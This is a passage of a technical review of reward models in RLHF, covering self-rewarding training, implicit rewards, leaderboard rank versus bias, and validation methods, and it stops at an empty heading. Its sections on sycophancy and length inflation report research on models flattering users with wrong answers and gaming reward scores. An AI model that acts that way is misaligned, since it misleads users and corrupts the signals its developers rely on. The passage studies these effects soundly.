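Self-judging dates from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). The paper argued that human judgement may limit a reward model trained on human preferences, and that a frozen reward model can't improve as the policy does. Yuan, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B over three iterations of a method that includes DPO on preferences the model labelled itself, and reported that both its answers and its judging improved. The final model scored above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023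 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

Later experiments with smaller models were less successful. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The Zephyr and Llama results come from Chen and colleagues, and the Mistral results come from Zhou and colleagues.

| Starting policy | Source of labels | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
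|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | DICE | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | Policy as judge | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3 8B after DPO | DICE | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3 8B after DPO | Policy as judge | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Policy as judge | 10.7 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Implicit reward | 10.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| Mistral 7B | External Skywork model | 10.2 | 12.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
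| Mistral 7B | Judge and implicit reward combined | 10.8 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 24.9 |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The declines of about 7 points in DICE's third round are much larger than that. The self-judging policies peaked after one or two rounds, and the one based on Llama ended below its starting point.

Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the decline. DICE's reward calculation may also have contributed. From the second round on, it compares the current policy with the previous one, so the labels reflect what the last round changed. If that round moved the policy in a wrong direction, the next set of labels will favour moving further in that direction.

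When a model labels its own preference data, an error such as favoring longer answers can build up over several rounds. Zhou and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct judge its own answers for three rounds, and its raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%. But its average answer also grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters, and its win rate after controlling for length barely changed, from 23.5% to 24.0%.

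The gains also reflect the preferences of GPT-4 models, which labeled UltraFeedback and graded the AlpacaEval responses. Chen and colleagues also tuned some of DICE's settings on AlpacaEval 2. However, both DICE policies improved on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, with a large Mistral model grading the responses. Zephyr's score rose from 10.2% to 18.5% and Llama's from 22.3% to 39.1%. None of the methods that Zhou and colleagues tried made much difference to scores on school mathematics or general knowledge.

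### When two internal labels disagree

Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on its own preference judgments and checked whether its implicit reward would have given the same labels. The two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance.

If the judge is right with probability $a$, the implicit reward with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

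$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

When $a$ is 0.5, this equals 0.5 for any $b$. A judge that guesses would therefore be enough to explain the result. Zhou and colleagues found that Mistral 7B's verdicts, excluding ties, were only about 50% accurate on RewardBench.

The remedy trains the policy so that its label as a judge agrees with the label from its implicit reward. At each step, the policy compares two of its own answers under two sets of judging instructions, with the answers in both orders. The average of these comparisons is the judge's estimate of which answer is better. A penalty moves this estimate and the implicit reward's estimate closer together whenever either estimate strongly favors one answer. DPO uses only the pairs for which both estimates favor the same answer.

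Keeping only the pairs on which the judge and the implicit reward agree helps if their errors are independent. For example, if the judge is right 60% of the time and the implicit reward 70% of the time, their shared label is right in 78% of the cases where they agree. If the judge guessed at random, the figure would stay at 70%. The filter doesn't remove errors that both labellers make, and training the two to agree can create more of these shared errors. On RewardBench, at least, the labels they agreed on were more accurate than the labels of either alone.

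The combined method raised Mistral 7B's win rate to 24.9%, compared with 15.9% using the external Skywork model. Consistency accounts for only part of this gain. In the third round, the full method added 6.4 points, but the policy still gained 4.2 without the consistency penalty and 3.9 without the filter. The policy also learned to judge with two sets of instructions, one of which AlpacaEval uses to measure the win rate. The policy's score on MT-Bench, a different set of conversation tasks, rose from 5.4 to 6.2 out of 10.

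### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

Lin and colleagues compared implicit rewards with conventional reward models, using three starting models and three preference datasets. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, both averaged about 77% accuracy. On pairs from five other datasets, the implicit rewards averaged 63.5% and the conventional models 66.3%, and the conventional model had the higher average in all nine combinations of starting model and training dataset.

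One proposed explanation is that an implicit reward is harder to learn, because the same model must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), using a puzzle that is much easier to check than to solve. A solution is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the conventional model, although the language model behind it couldn't produce a single valid route.

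Their own explanation starts with how each type of reward model calculates a score. A conventional reward model uses its internal representation of the whole answer, and language models tend to represent answers with similar meanings in similar ways. Training that raises the score of "Yes" is therefore likely to raise the score of "Sure" too. An implicit reward adds up the changes in the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose a policy can give only four answers to a question, and training makes "Yes" more likely and "No" less likely.

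| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| No (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.39 |
| Sure | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.36 |
| Nope | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.36 |

"Sure" and "Nope" lose the same share of their probability, so their implicit rewards are equal. Razin and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the answers are single tokens, the internal representations stay fixed, and neither test answer appeared in training.

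With longer answers, the order can even reverse. Making the words of an agreeing answer more likely can make a paraphrase of it less likely, because the paraphrase has different words in the same places. Similarly, making the words of a disagreeing answer less likely can make its paraphrase more likely. Razin and colleagues trained both types of reward model to prefer four agreeing answers to four disagreeing ones, then tested them on paraphrases. The conventional models got every pair right, while the implicit rewards got only about 2% right.

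They also trained both types on ordinary preference data, starting from six models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test answers | Conventional | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
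| RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset | Held-out RewardMATH pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit rewards did better when moved from UltraFeedback to mathematics and code, which the explanation based on wording doesn't predict. Lin and colleagues found the opposite with Gemma 2B. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning section as a conventional reward model and 71.7% as an implicit one. It is therefore not well established that implicit rewards have an advantage in unfamiliar subjects.

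The conventional models also produced wider gaps between scores, relative to the scores' overall spread, and wider gaps speed up PPO. When Chen and colleagues tried PPO with an implicit reward and little tuning, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.6 points and its raw win rate fell.

### What self-labelling can add

The best argument for internal labels is that they match the policy. They cover answers the policy gives, and a reward model from the policy's own lineage avoids the mismatch that hurt Llama-based reward models under PPO. But much of the benefit comes from sampling fresh answers, which a developer can also do with external labels. Chen and colleagues consider sampling one of the main sources of DICE's gains. When they trained Zephyr for a second round on the original pairs instead, its win rate fell from 13.4% to 5.0%.

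Internal labels save less money than they seem to. An implicit reward takes only two probability calculations per answer, using models the developer already has, but Lin and colleagues needed only about 36 GPU-hours to train a conventional 7B reward model on UltraFeedback. Preference data usually cost more, and DICE still needs them for its first round of DPO.

Using a model's own labels also makes a developer less dependent on another company's reward model and the preferences built into it, though outside judgements can still enter earlier, when the model learns to score answers. Zhou and colleagues used 2,000 examples with scores from Llama 3 70B to teach Mistral 7B to score its own answers.

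The main objection is that the labels contain no new information about what people want. An implicit reward can only extend the preferences in its training data to new answers, and a judge can add only what the policy learned elsewhere. Self-labeling can still help, because a policy may recognize good answers more reliably than it writes them. But this advantage is limited by the answers the policy writes. In the route puzzle, the implicit reward could identify a valid route almost every time, but the policy never produced one.

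Errors that a judge shares with the policy do the most harm when the policy is sometimes right. Suppose the policy gives the correct date of a treaty in 5 of 16 answers and the same wrong date in the other 11. An external labeller that can identify the correct date could mark one of the five as chosen. A judge with the same error as the policy would probably prefer the wrong date, and so might a reward based on log-probability alone, because the policy gives that date more often. If all 16 answers were wrong, even the external labeller couldn't correct the date, because DPO would have no correct answer to train on.

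Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good ones from other models. *Play Favorites* found that not every judge has it. Like a reward model's preference for text from its own model family, self-preference affects the labels only if it favours some candidates over others, such as the answers most typical of the policy. Training would then make the policy's usual style more common even where another style works better. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues measured this.

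### What a leaderboard rank says about each source

A developer can run a benchmark on a reward model trained on the project's own pairs. A score near chance would be a serious warning. A score that is merely lower than those of public models is weak evidence against the reward model, because PPO produced good policies using reward models from the policy's lineage despite their modest benchmark scores.

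An implicit reward's benchmark score applies only to the policy and reference model used to compute it. DICE replaces both after every round, so a published rank applies to the first round at most. Benchmarks also use answers from many other models, which may be worded differently from the policy's own. A poor rank could therefore understate how well the implicit reward orders the policy's answers, although the 500-pair comparison is too favourable to DICE to confirm this. How an implicit reward compares with a conventional reward model also depends on the preference data. Lin and colleagues found that Gemma 2B scored 5.7 points lower on RewardBench as an implicit reward than as a conventional reward model after training on UltraFeedback, but 3.8 points higher after training on votes from Chatbot Arena.

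For a policy that judges its own outputs, the most relevant benchmark entry is the same model tested as an LLM judge with similar instructions. Even a rough benchmark score can rule out a weak judge. Zhou and colleagues found that Mistral 7B's verdicts were 50% accurate, which is consistent with its lack of progress over three rounds. Its implicit reward was more accurate on the benchmark and worked better for training. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored about 60% as a judge but made almost no lasting gain in its length-controlled win rate, so a score above chance doesn't show that a model is good enough to label its own training data.

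## What rankings say about values, bias and safety

The case for choosing the top-ranked reward model depends partly on the premise that a policy with better downstream scores is better aligned. Studies that compare rankings with training results can't test this premise, because they measure little besides task performance and popularity. They judged success by scores on tasks such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, by votes from Chatbot Arena visitors, or by the score of a second reward model.

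None of these results shows whether a policy stereotypes people, corrects users who are wrong or favours some values over others. In a related objection, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personalized RewardBench* that reward-model benchmarks rely mostly on general qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, and that attempts to validate them have used unrelated question sets or LLM judges with generic instructions.

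### Social bias and leaderboard rank

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* compares RewardBench scores with results on five datasets about safety, morality and social bias. The researchers converted each dataset into pairs of answers.

| Dataset | Pairs | What the reward model compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gretel | 1,183 | A safe and an unsafe answer to a risky prompt |
| Moral Stories | 1,000 | An action that follows a social norm and one that breaks it, without a statement of the norm |
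| ETHICS | 24,920 | A better and a worse option in questions of common sense, justice, duty, virtue and well-being |
| StereoSet | 2,123 in each of two comparisons | A stereotypical sentence with an anti-stereotypical one, then with an irrelevant one |
| WinoGender | 240 in each of three comparisons | The same sentence with a male, female or neutral pronoun |

The first three datasets have correct answers, so they give an accuracy score. The other two show only which kind of response a reward model prefers. For example, one StereoSet item begins "My professor is a Hispanic man". The stereotypical continuation is that he came to the country illegally, the anti-stereotypical one is that he is a legal citizen, and the irrelevant one is about a bruised knee.

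Of the 27 models tested, 24 had RewardBench scores, which ranged from 47.8 to 95.0. Thirteen of these are dedicated reward models. The other 11 are policies trained with DPO or a related method and scored through their implicit rewards. The table gives Spearman correlations with the RewardBench score. For StereoSet, a positive correlation means that higher-ranked models preferred the anti-stereotype more often.

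| Measure | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Gretel accuracy | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Moral Stories accuracy | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| ETHICS accuracy | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Average of these three accuracies | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| StereoSet, all categories | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| StereoSet, race | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| StereoSet, religion | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| StereoSet, gender | −0.37 | 0.18 |
| StereoSet, profession | – | 0.51 |
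| WinoGender, female over male pronoun | −0.09 | −0.27 |

Across all 24 models, those ranked higher tend to judge safety and morality better. Part of this correlation comes from the difference between reward models and policies. Among the dedicated reward models, only the correlation for Gretel remains statistically significant.

The ranking looks better on stereotypes when the policies are left out. The correlation of 0.74 is the study's strongest result in favour of the ranking, and the seven highest-ranked reward models all significantly preferred the anti-stereotype for race. But the overall figure combines categories whose results differ in direction. The next table covers the five reward models that the researchers analysed in more detail. It gives the share of pairs in which each model scored the anti-stereotype higher, calculated from the published log-odds. A model with no preference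 would score 50%.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.0 | 37% | 39% | 56% | 56% | 47% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 92.8 | 36% | 42% | 57% | 60% | 49% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.5 | 33% | 39% | 54% | 54% | 46% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6 | 48% | 52% | 67% | 67% | 59% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2 | 36% | 40% | 50% | 58% | 45% |

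The Skywork model looks almost neutral overall because its preference for gender and occupational stereotypes cancels out its avoidance of racial and religious ones. The religion figures are rough because they rest on only 78 pairs. Among 16 dedicated reward models, including three without a RewardBench score, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 preferred occupational ones. None significantly preferred the reverse in either category, and models at every level of the ranking showed the preference for stereotypes.

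The ranking is also less useful near the top, where developers usually choose their reward models. Among the seven highest-ranked models, the correlation between RewardBench score and overall stereotype avoidance, calculated from the published results, is −0.57. Seven models are too few to establish that a higher rank leads to worse stereotype avoidance, but the correlation gives no support for using rank to choose among them.

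A strong preference for anti-stereotypes can also be a drawback, because the model may favor an irrelevant sentence over a relevant one that contains a stereotype. InternLM2-7B-Reward did so in 56% of pairs, compared with 5% to 13% for the other four models in the table. But when the researchers added an instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B-Reward's figure fell to 13%, and its overall preference for anti-stereotypes disappeared.

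Two tests of the same bias can also disagree. ArmoRM showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns on WinoGender, but it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models on StereoSet. A developer who ran only WinoGender would miss this bias.

### Values inherited from the base model

When the researchers compared models only within the same base-model family, the correlations for race and religion across the 24 models fell to about zero. The tendency of higher-ranked reward models to avoid these stereotypes may therefore come more from their base-model families than from anything the benchmark measures.

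*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tests the influence of the base model more directly. The researchers had ten leading reward models, built on Llama or Gemma, score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then looked up the scores for words from two lists developed by psychologists, one about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and one about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

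Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with the words. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. In earlier work, two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave their highest scores to different words, "Love" and "Freedom". Neither answer is wrong, so an accuracy test provides no basis for choosing between the models.

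To separate the effect of the base model from that of the training data, the researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings on about 77,000 Skywork pairs. The gap between them narrowed only during the first third of training. In further runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs. Even that amount didn't close the gap between Qwen-based reward models and the other two families. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words.

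The test covers mostly one-word answers, and the researchers did not train any policy on the reward models, so it is unclear how much of the difference would appear in ordinary conversation. Still, the result is a reason for caution about applying a top reward model's recipe to the policy's own base model. Doing so may work better for PPO, but the new reward model would probably share some of the base model's leanings and so do less to correct them in the policy.

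### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested whether public reward models encourage it. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then compared the two groups' average reward scores.

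On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The rate was similar across reward-model architectures, which suggests that switching architectures may not solve the problem.

Shapira and colleagues also derived how such a gap should affect training. Let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that endorse the user's mistake, $\Delta$ the average score of those answers minus the average score of the corrections, and $\beta$ the strength of the drift penalty. For light training, the share changes by about

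$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

If 30% of answers endorse the mistake and they score 0.2 higher on average than corrections, training with a penalty of 1 raises their share by about 4 percentage points. If corrections score 0.2 higher instead, the share falls by about the same amount. If the policy never endorses the mistake, $p = 0$ and the share doesn't change. The average gap in scores is a less reliable guide under strong optimization, because a few endorsing answers with very high scores can outweigh the rest.

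The reward models may have learned this preference from people. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect again in three datasets. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user, then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

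| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it occurs when the user is right. But Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured responses that agreed with invalid moral claims. Frick and colleagues used votes from the same site to judge their DPO-trained policies, so a policy could have gained votes by agreeing with users when it shouldn't.

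### From a biased reward to a biased policy

Shapira and colleagues come closest to tracing a public reward model's bias to its effects. They divided prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreement or correction, then used it for best-of-N selection among another model's answers. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. This shows that the bias affects selection, but doesn't establish that it affects training. They also found that a PPO-trained model was more sycophantic than its fine-tuned starting point, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward model's bias from other effects of the training.

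Bhattacharjee and colleagues did train policies, but with an LLM judge and rubrics instead of a conventional reward model. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that an automated search had flagged as likely to encourage sycophancy. Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one favouring it and the other favouring its opposite. Opus's instructions didn't mention sycophancy, yet the rubric favouring social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users "even when the user is factually wrong".

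They used each rubric to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO for 1,000 steps. The policies trained with rubrics that favoured the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral one. The favouring rubric led to more inappropriate agreement than its opposite for all 20 values, and the difference grew during training. However, these values came from a search for ones likely to show an effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

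Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy in finished models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each training stage. The preference stage raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after fine-tuning on example answers, before any preference training.

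Here too, an average can hide opposite changes. Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised Tülu 3 8B's agreement with users' opinions from 84.8% to 92.0%, but reduced how often the model abandoned correct answers under pressure from 50.9% to 45.1%. This fits Shapira and colleagues' prediction that the same reward can increase sycophancy on some prompts and reduce it on others, though Yang and colleagues didn't measure the reward behind either change.

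None of these studies measured a bias in several public reward models, trained a policy on each, and checked whether the policies' bias was proportional to the reward models'. The work on stereotypes and inherited values examined only the reward models' scores. There is good reason to expect that biases reach the policy, but these studies don't show how much of a reward model's bias carries over.

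### Whose preferences count

Even an unbiased record of people's choices can contain disagreement. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 pairs of answers, and everyone agrees on which answer is better in 800. In the other 200, the same 70% of people always prefer a blunt answer and the other 30% always prefer a gentle one, so the builders mark the blunt answer as correct. Reward models A and B each rank 760 of the agreed pairs correctly. On the disputed pairs, A always scores the blunt answer higher, while B does so half the time.

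| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 96% | 86% |
| Agreement with the majority group | 96% | 86% |
| Agreement with the minority group | 76% | 86% |
| Disputed pairs ordered as the minority prefers | 0 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

The leaderboard places A ten points ahead, although A disagrees with the 30% minority on every disputed pair. There is a case for A, because its average agreement across the whole population is also higher, at 90% compared with 86%. Whether that justifies never giving the minority the answer they prefer on those pairs is an ethical question that accuracy can't settle.

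A reward model trained on individual votes could in principle record how divided people are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 70% of voters prefer a blunt answer and 30% prefer the alternative, the scores differ by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Best-of-N and DPO labelling ignore the size of that difference and choose the blunt answer every time. Reinforcement learning can have nearly the same effect when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy is small. If a policy starts by giving each kind of answer half the time, the optimal policy after training gives the blunt answer 70% of the time with a drift penalty of 1, and 99.98% of the time with a penalty of 0.1.

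Real disagreement can be larger than in this example. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), the agreement rate for sycophancy implies that annotators were unanimous on only 19 of 85 examples and split two to one on the other 66, even with ties excluded. The opposite signs for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggest that the choice of annotators matters, though the two datasets also contain different conversations.

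Ma and colleagues built a benchmark around such differences. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains a chosen answer that meets a particular user's criteria and a rejected answer that doesn't. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer above 4 out of 5 on average for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but gave the rejected answers only about 1.5 for meeting the user's criteria.

On Ma and colleagues' benchmark of personalized preferences, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject area. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the published RewardBench 2 table, got 67% to 72%. The older InternLM2-7B-Reward did better than Skywork in two of the three areas, although it scores almost 9 points lower in that table. The models didn't see the user's profile in the main test, because standard reward models did worse with it. Their scores therefore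 reflect how closely individual tastes match general ones. Ma and colleagues report that results on their benchmark tracked best-of-N and PPO outcomes better than earlier personalized benchmarks did. A developer using one reward score for all users would still have to decide whose criteria to apply.

### How far safety and factuality scores help

Leaderboards test part of alignment quality. Safety and factuality together make up a third of the RewardBench 2 average. Among dedicated reward models, scores on RewardBench and on the Gretel safety data have a correlation of 0.70, which suggests that results on such tests partly carry over to other safety data. Some of that correlation is expected, though, because safety made up a quarter of the RewardBench average used in the comparison.

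How well a safety score carries over also depends on the type of risk. For four of the five reward models studied in detail, discrimination was the weakest of Gretel's five risk categories, with accuracy between 76% and 86%. The same four got more than 90% right on information hazards, such as leaks of personal data. A high safety score is therefore better evidence of how a reward model handles requests for dangerous or private information than of how it handles unfair treatment.

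Factuality scores have a similar gap, because a reward model that scores the right answer highest on a neutral question may still score agreement higher when the user suggests a wrong answer. The prompts that Shapira and colleagues used differ from ordinary factual questions mainly in the user's stated belief, and that difference was enough to make many reward models favour the wrong answer.

Neither domain resolves disagreements about values. RewardBench 2's safety domain leaves out contested requests, which makes the labels more reliable but removes the cases where a developer most needs to know which responses a reward model scores higher.

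## How to validate a reward model before it labels data

Leaderboards rarely include a developer's own prompts or answers from the developer's policy, and they may leave out contested requests. The developer can test shortlisted reward models on all three, and most of these tests don't require training a policy.

### Answers from the policy itself

The developer first has the policy answer a random sample of the prompts planned for training, for example 16 times for each of 1,500 prompts. A reward model that judges other models' answers well may not judge these well. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built ten policies and ten reward models of increasing quality from Llama 2 7B and combined them in PPO runs on Stack Exchange questions. Beyond a certain quality, better reward models no longer produced better policies.

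The best reward model could still tell good answers from bad ones in the datasets. But when two of the policies answered 1,000 prompts and annotators picked the better answer to each, the reward model's choices differed from the annotators' 35% of the time according to the abstract, and about 40% according to the detailed results. Larger versions of Llama 2 did no better. Annotators also disagree with one another, so reward-model errors don't explain all of the mismatch.

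Lu and colleagues devised a measure called SEAM to find the prompts that cause such trouble without human labels. For a prompt $x$ it is

$$\text{SEAM}(x) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{X}} \pi(y \mid x)\,\varepsilon(y)$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is a set of answers chosen to mislead the reward model, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the policy's probability of writing each one, and $\varepsilon(y)$ is how far the reward model scores it above a known better answer (zero if it doesn't). A prompt is risky if the policy is likely to write answers that the reward model overrates. The misleading answers can be good answers to similar questions, deliberately poor answers from GPT-4, or text that attack software has altered to fool the reward model.

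Removing the 20% of prompts that scored worst on SEAM improved the trained policy by 4.5%, while removing 20% at random made no significant difference. The version that used GPT-4's answers worked best, but GPT-4 also graded the trained policies. The implementation also replaces the probability in SEAM's definition with a length-averaged logarithm. Because this logarithm is negative, less likely answers count more heavily, which is the reverse of the intended weighting. SEAM is better suited to filtering prompts for one reward model than to choosing between reward models.

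### Trusted labels

The developer then needs labels from a source more reliable than the candidate reward models. A program can check some answers, and people with enough time and access to search tools can compare the rest. Human labels are noisy too. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites earlier work in which annotators agreed on 73% of comparisons for general instructions.

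If every pair has a right answer and annotators err independently, 73% agreement means that each annotator is right about 84% of the time. A reward model with a true accuracy of $a$ will then appear to have an accuracy of

$$0.84\,a + 0.16\,(1-a)$$

True accuracies of 75% and 80% would show up as about 67% and 70%. The two candidates stay in the same order, but the gap shrinks by a third, so detecting it takes more labels.

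### Comparing candidates on the same pairs

Suppose candidate A orders 75% of the policy's pairs correctly and candidate B orders 80% correctly. If each judged its own set of pairs, the number of labelled pairs needed for each candidate would be

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.80 \times 0.20)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The two candidates together would need about 2,180 labels.

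If both candidates judge the same pairs, the developer can use the same paired test as for leaderboard items, which counts only the pairs that they order differently. Let $D$ be the share of such pairs. The number of pairs needed is then

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{D} + 0.84\sqrt{D - 0.05^2}\big)^2}{0.05^2}$$

| Pairs on which A and B disagree | Disagreements that B gets right | Pairs to score | Labels needed |
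|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 310 | 31 |
| 20% | 62.5% | 630 | 125 |
| 35% (independent errors) | 57% | 1,100 | 380 |

The numbers in the last column are much smaller because the developer can score every pair first and pay for labels only where the candidates disagree. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, the developer needs 125 labels instead of 2,180. If the labels are only 84% accurate, that rises to about 270. A majority vote of three annotators would reduce the number of pairs to about 170 but require about 500 judgements, so labelling more pairs once each is cheaper.

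These labels measure only the gap between A and B, so both could still be poor. Labeling another 100 pairs drawn at random would estimate each one's accuracy, with a standard error of about 4 points. The developer should also draw the original pairs at random, because selecting pairs by a candidate's own scores gives that candidate an advantage.

The disagreement rate also limits how much the choice can matter. If B is right in a share $w$ of the disagreements, its lead in accuracy is

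$$D\,(2w - 1)$$

If two candidate reward models disagree on 3% of pairs, their accuracy can differ by at most 3 percentage points. If the better one is right in 60% of those disagreements, the gap is 0.6 points. A developer who cares only about gaps of 5 points or more can stop comparing two candidates if they disagree on less than 5% of pairs. With a 60–40 split, they would have to disagree on 25% of pairs to be 5 points apart.

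For PPO, some ranking errors matter less than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proposes harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong order as an error if the worse answer scores below the policy's average on that prompt. Suppose that average is 1.0, the better answer scores 0.2 and the worse one 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but PPO would generally make both answers less likely. A low score for a mediocre answer can even help, because it keeps the policy from settling on that answer before finding a better one.

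Shang and colleagues trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models, repeating each combination three times, and used another reward model as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the policies' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. There is little justification for using harm-aware accuracy with DPO, because DPO uses only the order within each pair.

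### Score spread and length

The same scores show how far apart each candidate reward model rates the policy's answers to the same prompt. Razin and colleagues showed that this spread affects the speed of PPO. The spread can also reveal label noise that is hard to see in accuracy. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets, the resulting reward models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

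For length, the developer can check whether longer answers to the same prompt get higher scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, turned this kind of check into a forecast. When a developer replaces one reward model with another, they predict that the average of any feature $f$ of the answers, such as length, will change by about

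$$\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}_x(f,\; r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big]$$

The covariance measures whether answers with more of the feature gain more from the switch than other answers to the same prompt. The coefficient $\kappa$ depends on the training settings and the number of steps. Suppose four answers have the following lengths and score changes.

| Length in tokens | New score minus old score |
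|---|---|
| 100 | −0.03 |
| 200 | −0.01 |
| 300 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 0.03 |

The covariance is 2.5. Wang and colleagues fitted a coefficient of 49 for length after 200 steps, so if every prompt looked like this one, small differences in score would make answers about 120 tokens longer.

Researchers tested the forecast by training reward models to value headings, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources more or less than before. They fixed the predictions in advance, using 16 answers to each of 200 prompts, then did 54 training runs starting from six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The forecast was consistent across the six versions for 20 changes, and it predicted the direction of all 20 correctly. It also explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, list markers and length.

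An alternative forecast measured how much deleting a feature from an answer lowered its score. It explained only 50% overall and 7% for length, where the covariance explained 84%. A deletion test shows which features a reward model rewards, but not which of the policy's answers benefit from them.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the original reward model with three better ones. Their forecast, which kept the coefficients from the earlier runs, explained 66% of the changes. This is the most convincing test of any policy-specific method from 2025 and 2026, although it covers only one small policy and a narrow set of reward models. A developer with a shortlist of reward models could treat one as the old model and forecast what each of the others would change.

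Correcting a length bias requires choosing the size of the penalty carefully. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), answers averaged 240 tokens before reinforcement learning, 272 after training with a length penalty of 1, and 44 after training with a penalty of 10.

### Reading the disagreements

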